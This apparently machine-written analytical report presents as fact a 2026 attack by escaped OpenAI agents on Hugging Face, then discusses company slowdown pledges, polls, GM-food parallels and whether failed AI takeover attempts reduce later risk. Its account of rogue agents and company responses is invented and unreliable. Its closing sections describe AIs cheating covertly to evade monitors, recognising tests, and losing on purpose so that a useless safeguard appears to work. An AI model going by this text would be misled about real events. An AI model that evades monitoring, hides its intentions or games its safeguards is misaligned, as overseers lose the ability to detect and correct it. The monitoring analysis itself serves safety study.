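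On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

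The suit looks weak because each leader could have reached and stated the same opinion independently. It still puts the companies in an awkward position, since not slowing down would be the best evidence that they made no illegal agreement to slow down.

### What the companies had done by early December

| Date (2026) | Step | Kind | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees' letter | Statement | None |
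| 12 September | Amodei's essay and the endorsements | Statement | Anthropic promises to admit evaluators |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Costly act | A replacement follows 50 days later |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Audits and board oversight, but no limit on speed |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has staff-like access | Costly act | Outsiders can examine internal systems |
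| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait and a training delay | Costly act | Next training run starts at least six weeks late |

None of these steps was a binding rule. The accord came closest, since President Trump signed it with six companies, including Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his mind about a slowdown. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give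 the accord legal force. In November, however, Trump promised to block rules that would stifle the industry. The bills in Congress had not become law.

**Evaluators.** Anthropic kept its promise within five weeks. It gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI had made the same commitment in September.

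In the first results from this access, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment put the speed-up in Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at about twofold, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company wanted to withhold anything that might help other developers move faster. That is sensible if the aim is to slow the race, but it means readers must take the conclusions largely on trust.

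Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last objection is the most serious, since a bank cannot remove its supervisor. But METR's agreement lets it disclose when Anthropic has redacted material and whether important findings depend on that material, and METR used this power in its first report.

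**Safeguards and releases.** Most of OpenAI's changes in this period dealt with the failures behind the July attack. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company now trains its models without internet access, stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are real improvements, but a company whose agents had just escaped would want them even if it did not intend to slow down.

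OpenAI says its stricter requirements are delaying releases, and the cancelled model supports this. But the industry as a whole kept releasing new models quickly. OpenAI released a cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November and GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

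**Delays at Anthropic.** *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced Anthropic's first steps to slow its own research. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next system. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the run moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research on improving later ones. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

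Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, and six such waits come to only 84 days. Even this overstates the delay, because researchers can go on using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days costs

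w × (1 − 1/k)

days of progress. With a new model that speeds up research by 20%, a 14-day wait costs just over two days, and six of them cost 14. If each model doubled the speed of research, six waits would cost 42 days. The proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would cost 10 to 15 days per model in the slower case and 30 to 45 in the faster one.

The wait may be more useful as time for testing. OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had started breaking into Hugging Face, so two weeks of close study before a model joins the research effort could catch a problem while it is still easy to contain. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer.

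Investors did not seem to think these steps would be expensive. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a company's shares more often fall after it announces a serious sacrifice.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their limits would apply to later systems, whereas Anthropic delayed a training run it had been about to start.

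### Telling pacing from business as usual

Release dates don't reliably show how fast a company is developing AI, because it can keep building better models without releasing them. Anthropic published a chart in December that includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Cancelling a release protects the public from that model but may hardly slow research on its successor.

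Training compute can also be a misleading measure of a model's capability. 凤凰网 also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A cap at that level would not have blocked them.

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model. He suggested that companies each adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning,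 the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and carry out tasks.

Loss can be a poor guide to capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives two of Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Companies could also shift their loss figures by changing how they train or test. Worst of all, a limit on loss might lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

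*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so even good measures may not keep up. This is a reason to look at what companies do, and not only at scores. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company expects these numbers to change if developers coordinate a slowdown, so they can serve as a baseline. If AI is doing more of the research a year from now and oversight has not improved, Anthropic will find it hard to say that it has been pacing its development.

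The clearest evidence would be a company that named a limit in advance, reached it before its monitoring was good enough, and stopped while a rival continued. No company had faced that choice by early December. An easier test comes in January, when Anthropic's postponed training run is due to begin. If Anthropic used the computers meant for that run to do reinforcement learning on existing models in the meantime, the delay will have reordered its work more than it slowed progress. METR's staff are well placed to find out whether it did. Anthropic could redact the figures, but METR could tell the public that it had done so.

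## Public backlash after an AI disaster

AI companies can drop a voluntary pledge when it becomes expensive, unless voters push governments to hold them to it. Most Americans already wanted AI regulated before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By October, more of them treated it as a priority, but the AI measures on the ballot in November were about data centres, not rogue agents. Europe's resistance to genetically modified food shows how public distrust can lead to decades of restraint.

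### Polls before and after the July attack

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June survey, found that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation.

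In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Opinion moved most on whether AI should be a political priority. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose by four percentage points between December 2025 and August 2026, then by ten in the next two months. Inflation was still far ahead, chosen by 61%.

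| Pollster | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | AI is a top-five priority | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August 2026), 16% (September), 21% (October) |
| Navigator Research | Wants more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
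| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
| YouGov | Worried that AI will end humanity | Liberals 42%, conservatives 45% (2023) | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% (September 2026) |

The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain all of the rise in priority. The full account came out in late August, company leaders called for a slowdown in September, and candidates were running ads about AI throughout. The large change on Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life came before the attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and the September result was slightly lower than the one in March. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that anger had also been growing, but its two surveys are almost two years apart.

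Fear of human extinction from AI has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that nearly all the increase since 2023 was on the left. Concern about the pace of AI development is more widely shared. In a survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% of all respondents and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

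Small changes in a poll's wording make a large difference to its results, since people can worry about something they don't expect to happen. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from September, found 73% "very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while only 27% in Jain's poll thought extinction likely.

The same Quinnipiac poll suggests that the public might blame humans, including AI company leaders, after an attack. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents doing it (33%), and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If a company said its AI had acted alone, many people would probably suspect it was making an excuse.

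### Experiments on AI failures

There seems to be no published experiment comparing the policy views of people shown a report of an AI takeover attempt with those of people shown a different report, but two experiments on smaller failures suggest that distrust would spread to other AI systems. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung told people that an American state had allocated disability benefits wrongly. People were more likely to expect the same failure in another state if an algorithm had made the mistake than if a human official had. In *The AI Double Standard* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis found that one AI's immoral behaviour made people think worse of AIs in general, while a human assistant's bad behaviour had much less effect on their view of other humans.

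After a takeover attempt, the public might turn against AI in general before regulators work out which models are related to the attacker.

Political consultants have tested messages about AI risk on audiences. In the first round of Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), people supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly persuasive to liberals but not to conservatives. Engagious revised its script for the second round after the full extent of the Hugging Face attack became known, so comparing the two rounds cannot isolate the effect of the incident.

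*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more careful method, asking people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations. These differed, for example, in whether they aimed at safety or innovation and whether governments or technology firms wrote them. This method can show which rules people prefer, but not how a disaster would change those preferences.

### What the movements want

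PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises lawful protests and wants an international treaty to halt training of the most powerful models until developers can show the models are safe. StopAI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AI more capable than people, and police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

Other groups have more immediate aims. Local campaigns oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise. Parents' groups, some led by people whose children died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, want age limits and the right to sue. Hollywood screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI.

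These groups could march together after a disaster and still disagree about what to demand. A neighbourhood campaign may be satisfied if a company builds its data centre in another county, but that would not advance PauseAI's goal of pausing AI development. Construction unions often support data centres because their members get jobs building them. Some critics of AI's present harms think talk of extinction helps companies advertise how powerful their products are.

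*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six groups. Political committees from the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million on the midterms, compared with $27.9 million from investors and companies that favour lighter rules. Opponents of the industry were therefore well funded even without a disaster, though they had not agreed on a common programme.

### Violence and threats

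In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from one of StopAI's founders. StopAI said that he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police and AI companies.

In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house and threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The man had posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no role in the organisation. The same month, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. The shooter left a note reading "No Data Centers".

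These are isolated cases, and the movements' leaders publicly rejected violence. After an attack that killed thousands, more people might think violence was justified. A group's leaders also have little control over somebody who only reads its forum. Violence could weaken the case for outside inspection too, because companies would have a good reason to hide where their staff and computers are.

### Whether AI moved votes in the midterms

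Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Their candidates had talked about technology far more than in earlier elections. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about technology. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. The most common themes in the 2026 ads were living costs and corruption, but one ad in Montana featured an AI safety researcher warning of extinction.

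Polls appear to contradict each other about whether this mattered:

- Fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote in a New York Times/Siena poll, and 3% called AI the country's most important problem in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*
- AI came last, at 1%, in a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal that asked what drove people's votes, as Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports.
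- NBC's exit poll found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56%, according to Gage.

The results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major but choose only one as the most important. However, the 56% figure does not show how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned data centres. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

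The libertarian magazine Reason disagreed, arguing in *It was a data center election after all* (2026) that anger about data centres added to anger about prices. The article concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, but suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too. That is possible, but the evidence would look the same if the ads hadn't worked.

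Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication had records favouring rapid AI adoption. This is weak evidence without a comparison with the Republicans who won. In South Carolina, Republican senator Darline Graham, who had received $4.5 million from AI interests, lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". The opponent also attacked her over living costs and her ties to President Trump, so the result can't show how much the data centre issue mattered.

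The local ballot measures are much clearer, because people were voting directly on data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

The election may still lead to stronger AI laws, even though most voters had other priorities. Hashim expected the new Congress to pass a bill with tough safety standards early in 2027, although it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

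### Genetically modified food in Europe

Europe's restrictions on GM food followed a disaster unrelated to genetic engineering. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government announced that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably infected humans. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain. The first large shipments of American GM soybeans arrived in Europe that autumn, when many people no longer believed official statements about food.

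Shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. British supermarkets had been selling clearly labelled GM tomato purée since February 1996, and it sold well. But the GM soybeans came mixed with ordinary ones and went into many processed foods without a label, so people who wanted to avoid them could not.

Retailers acted before lawmakers did. In 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own products, and most of its large rivals soon followed. Ordinary soy and maize were available at little extra cost, and no supermarket wanted to be the last one selling food that worried its customers. Campaigners only had to persuade a handful of companies rather than millions of shoppers.

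The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops from late 1998 until 2004. New laws in 2003 required labels on food with GM ingredients and records of where those ingredients came from. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the halt in approvals had broken trade rules, but the labelling laws remained. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban GM crops on their own territory without proving a health risk, and more than half have done so. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

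These restrictions have outlasted much of the fear. In a 2010 survey, about two-thirds of Europeans said they were worried about GM food. In 2019, only about a quarter chose it from a list of food concerns. The questions were different, so the real fall may be smaller. Major scientific reviews have not found approved GM foods more dangerous than conventional ones, but EU negotiators did not agree to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants until December 2025.

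Banks, hospitals and insurers could refuse to buy or insure AI from a developer whose model had attacked people, much as supermarkets gave up GM soy. This would be harder for them than it was for the supermarkets if no unrelated model could do the same work.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In a 1972 essay, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public concern about many problems follows a cycle with five stages:

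1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and they feel confident that society can solve the problem.
3. They learn how much a solution would cost, including what they would have to give up.
4. Many become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. Attention settles at a low level, though the agencies and laws created during the alarm often survive.

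Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurts only a minority, when the arrangements causing it benefit many other people, and when it stops being exciting news.

GM food matches the last stage of Downs's account, because the laws stayed when concern faded. It fits the third stage poorly, because avoiding GM ingredients cost shoppers very little and they never had much reason to change their minds. Nuclear power is closer to the account, since several countries returned to it when energy ran short. Pandemic funding fell after the emergency, but wastewater monitoring and faster vaccine methods remained.

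Downs did not say how long each stage should last, which makes the theory hard to disprove. Almost any issue that rises and later falls in the polls can seem to confirm it. The theory is more useful as a reason to ask who would lose out from restraint and when they would notice.

Most Americans have not yet had to give anything up for AI regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but agreeing to that in a survey is easier than losing a tool they use every day. But Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent AI users wanted more regulation, so support doesn't come only from people with nothing to give up.

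Restrictions imposed after a failed takeover attempt could cause hardship immediately. If governments withdrew hundreds of models, patients might wait longer for scans and companies might lay off staff while the deaths were still in the news. The public could then be torn between concern about another attack and anger about the restrictions. Officials who wanted lasting rules would have the best chance of passing them in the first few months, along with laws creating a regulator and a budget that did not depend on continued public alarm.

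The Guardian columnist Timothy Garton Ash doubts that even an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would make humanity protect itself. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* replies that he looks to treaties and cooperation among elites and overlooks the public. The GM food case supports the reply, because campaigners and shoppers changed an industry that governments had been ready to approve. But European supermarkets could drop GM soy without worrying that a hostile state would use it to gain a military advantage, a worry that can arise with AI.

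### Backlash against the wrong target

People can more easily oppose an AI they can see. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers, so a boycott of ChatGPT or a ban on chatbots in schools would not have affected it directly. Residents have power over a data centre because it is a large building that needs local permission, but they have no similar power over a training run inside it.

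The main objections to data centres also have little to do with rogue AI. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use. A company could answer both objections by paying for its own power station and recycling its water, without any limit on the models it trains.

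Still, limits on data centres might slow AI development by accident. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. The effect on dangerous research would depend on how companies used the computers they had. Suppose a company plans to use 60% of its computing power to serve customers and 40% for research, but restrictions leave it with a fifth less than it had planned. If it cut only customer services, they would lose a third of their computing power. The public would see less AI, but the research most likely to produce a dangerous model would continue as before.

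European food policy has a similar gap. The EU imports millions of tonnes of soy a year for animal feed, most of it genetically modified, and shops can sell the resulting meat, milk and eggs without a GM label. The campaign against GM food removed GM ingredients from the products people could check but had little effect on the much larger use of GM crops in animal feed.

Public anger can lead to a more targeted response when officials know who was responsible. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Waymo, a rival company, kept operating and expanded.

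After an AI attack, the public would need to learn which model was responsible, how its developer had been using it and whether other companies were doing the same. Laws that required developers to report serious internal incidents and allowed independent investigators to publish their findings would help voters demand limits on internal development as well as on the products and buildings they can see.

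## Whether a failed attempt lowers or raises the risk of a later catastrophe

A failed takeover attempt could make a later AI catastrophe less likely by persuading people to act on the danger. It could also make one more likely by damaging the institutions that would have to act, or by frightening rival states into a race. The net effect would depend mostly on how people respond.

### Evidence and effect

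A failed attempt would show that developers can produce an AI that seeks control, which some experts doubt, so people should raise their estimate of the danger. The attempt itself could also increase or reduce that danger. It could reduce it by prompting precautions, just as a mild heart attack is evidence of a diseased heart but can lengthen a patient's life by leading to treatment.

Suppose people think they are equally likely to be in a dangerous world, where the risk of catastrophe is 38%, or a milder one, where it is 2%. Their overall estimate is 20%. Suppose also that a failed attempt has a 30% chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 2% chance in the milder one. If one happens, the chance that they are in the dangerous world becomes

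(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 94%

and their estimate of the risk rises to about 36%. If governments then cut the risk by a third, it falls to 24%. That is higher than the 20% people believed before the attempt, so the attempt seems to have made things worse. In fact it lowered the risk, which had been 36% all along for anyone who knew what the attempt revealed.

Reactions to the Hugging Face attack are easy to misread as claims that it increased the danger of a later catastrophe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Why Hugging Face worries me* (2026) that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up". Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident far more severe than she had expected. Both were describing what they had learned about the danger from the attack.

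### How an attempt could lower the risk

A failed attempt might end the dispute over whether misaligned AIs would seek control. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes people who dismiss an event as speculative until it happens. He writes that they can then at least help work out how to respond.

The essayist Gwern doubts that people are so easily persuaded. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people decide for themselves whether an event counts as one. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened its users, many found the threats funny because it could not carry them out. Engineers patched the problem and people got used to it. Similarly, some people take the Cold War's near misses as proof that nuclear war was never likely. They say they will worry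 when there is a real warning, but seldom specify what that would be.

Some of the reaction to the Hugging Face attack fits Gwern's account. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. But at least one influential person, Dario Amodei, changed position. He had once written that much stronger action on AI would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", as quoted in *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In September 2026 he gave the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

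Gwern's objection is also weaker when the attempt kills people, since nobody could call that a minor bug. It is strongest when people catch the AI before it acts.

A failed attempt is also supposed to create political will. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are bad at acting on predictions and much better at responding to failures they have seen. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists what followed OpenAI's disclosure in July. Within two months, 30 House Democrats had sent the company 23 questions, the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. That is a lot of activity for an attack that injured nobody, but none of it had produced a federal law by early December.

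Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are less hopeful. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes, so any clear disaster would come from a much weaker one. Companies could then say that the weak AI had failed because it was too stupid, and that the solution was a smarter one. They also point out that COVID-19 did not lead the world to ban the riskiest virus research, even though a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic. The United States has since banned federal funding for such research, in 2026, but the ban was late and partial, so it does little to refute their argument.

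Politicians might use a small disaster to justify a ban on superintelligence. The September 11 attacks led the United States to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. A shock can therefore produce a drastic response if people in power have one ready.

Researchers could also examine the AI's weights and logs to learn how its goals had formed. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers understand their models too poorly to benefit much from this. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

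Investigators can learn more than this suggests. The Hugging Face investigators established the agents' motives in six days, even though the transcripts alone were about as long as 10,000 novels, as Semafor reports. But their brief did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, which developers would most need to know to prevent another attempt.

Finally, an attack would push companies and governments to strengthen their computers, power grids and emergency plans. This benefit is the most dependable, because a bank will fix a security flaw whether or not it believes the AI wanted power. But stronger defences can also become a substitute for prevention, since they don't require companies to build AI more slowly. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a call for collective defence against AI cyberattacks that contained no binding commitments.

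### Damage and racing

A badly damaged country might be unable to carry out the reforms it wanted. Its regulators could be dealing with hunger and blackouts, and its best engineers would be repairing the grid instead of studying AI. The same damage could slow AI development by destroying data centres or chip factories, but only until someone rebuilt them. AI companies might also recover sooner than the agencies meant to supervise them.

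Fear could also speed up a race between states. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, where the first to deploy a very powerful AI wins everything. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of the investment and π the chance that the AI is safe. If it is unsafe, both sides lose D, whoever deployed it. Going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − π)D. The shared loss cancels out, so each side deploys as soon as

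πV > I

In this model, a warning shot that convinces leaders that D is enormous changes nothing. It could even accelerate the race if each side thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it changed the payoffs. For example, governments could make developers put down a deposit that they would lose for deploying an AI without a safety certificate, or require the winner to share its gains.

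The cancellation depends on assuming that if one side waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI. If waiting makes it less likely that anyone will deploy one, D matters again. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race starts. In that model, restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first.

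A failed attempt would also lower leaders' estimates of π, the probability that an AI is safe. If their estimate fell from 80% to 40%, the prize would have to be worth at least 2.5 times the investment, up from 1.25 times. Under Tan's formula they would then wait longer, unless they already valued the prize at a thousand times the investment.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests if the state fears losing control of AI. Its evidence includes the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic AI risks, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up soon afterwards. These show that governments can act quickly when alarmed, but neither the declaration nor the institutes limited what companies could build. The Cold War cases are just as mixed, since Sputnik contributed to an arms race and the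 Cuban missile crisis was followed by both treaties and more missiles.

### Selection for stealth

After a failed attempt, developers would try to train the behaviour out of related models, but they might remove only the signs of it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models this with an AI that can cheat on its tasks openly or covertly. Developers withhold the reward when a monitor detects cheating.

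These invented figures illustrate the model for a task the AI knows it cannot solve honestly. Successful cheating earns a reward of 1. Cheating lowers the AI's net reward by 0.05, and concealing the cheating lowers it by another 0.05.

| | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | Giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the monitor notices | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Payoff before the penalty | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
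| Payoff after the penalty | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |

The penalty changes the AI's best strategy from cheating openly to cheating covertly. The monitor then flags 40% of the cheating instead of 90%, so the penalty seems to have worked even though the AI cheats just as often. Not cheating would become the AI's best strategy only if the monitor caught more than 90% of concealed cheating.

Hochberg cites an experiment in which researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. With enough training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions. In an older example from artificial life, a researcher eliminated digital organisms that reproduced too fast, and the survivors evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it ran.

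A penalty can still restore honest work when the AI is confident it can solve the task without cheating. Developers can also fix the flaw that rewards cheating, or reward an AI for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI leaves the rewards unchanged for training samples that its misalignment monitors flag, because punishing the flagged behaviour might teach models to hide it. Hochberg also recommends a second monitor that developers never use in training. If it detects much more cheating than the first, the AI is probably hiding its cheating from the first monitor.

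The model is less certain to apply to takeover attempts, because an AI might cheat thousands of times during training but attempt a takeover only once. Developers would therefore have to train against simulated attempts, and the AI might learn to behave well only in simulations.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that training penalises only the violations it detects. In the same way, drivers are fined only where someone notices, so they slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it. Training therefore cannot favour an AI that always obeys a rule over one that obeys only when it would otherwise get caught, and a behavioural test cannot tell the two apart if the second AI recognises the test.

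A trained model might learn to obey the rule even when no one is watching, but good behaviour in tests would not prove it. Baum and colleagues do not claim that every model would break the rule when unobserved, but they conclude that for the most serious rules, engineers should make violations impossible, for example by denying an AI access to what it could misuse.

People might still trust a superficial fix, especially if they badly wanted their AI services back. A capable AI could encourage this trust by losing on purpose, in a way that made a useless safeguard appear to have stopped it. This would be dangerous for the AI, since people might find its other copies while investigating, but the possibility is still a reason not to judge a safeguard by one apparent success.

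Cotra worries that the Hugging Face attack may have been the last clear warning. Later groups of agents could hide their activity better, and companies could cover up the problems they find without fixing them. If so, each badly handled failure would make the next one harder to detect.

### What a warning shot needs to work

Researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to produce an effective response. They used these conditions to assess AI-assisted pandemics, military AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and left rogue AI for later work. The table applies the conditions to a failed takeover attempt.

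| Condition | Meaning | A failed takeover attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Uncertain, since a patient AI would wait |
| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | Probably, unless AI is improving very fast |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes if people die, no if the evidence is a set of files |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Usually |
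| Unexpected | It surprises those who doubted the danger | Yes, unless smaller incidents have made it seem normal |
| Attribution | People accept that AI caused it | Uncertain |
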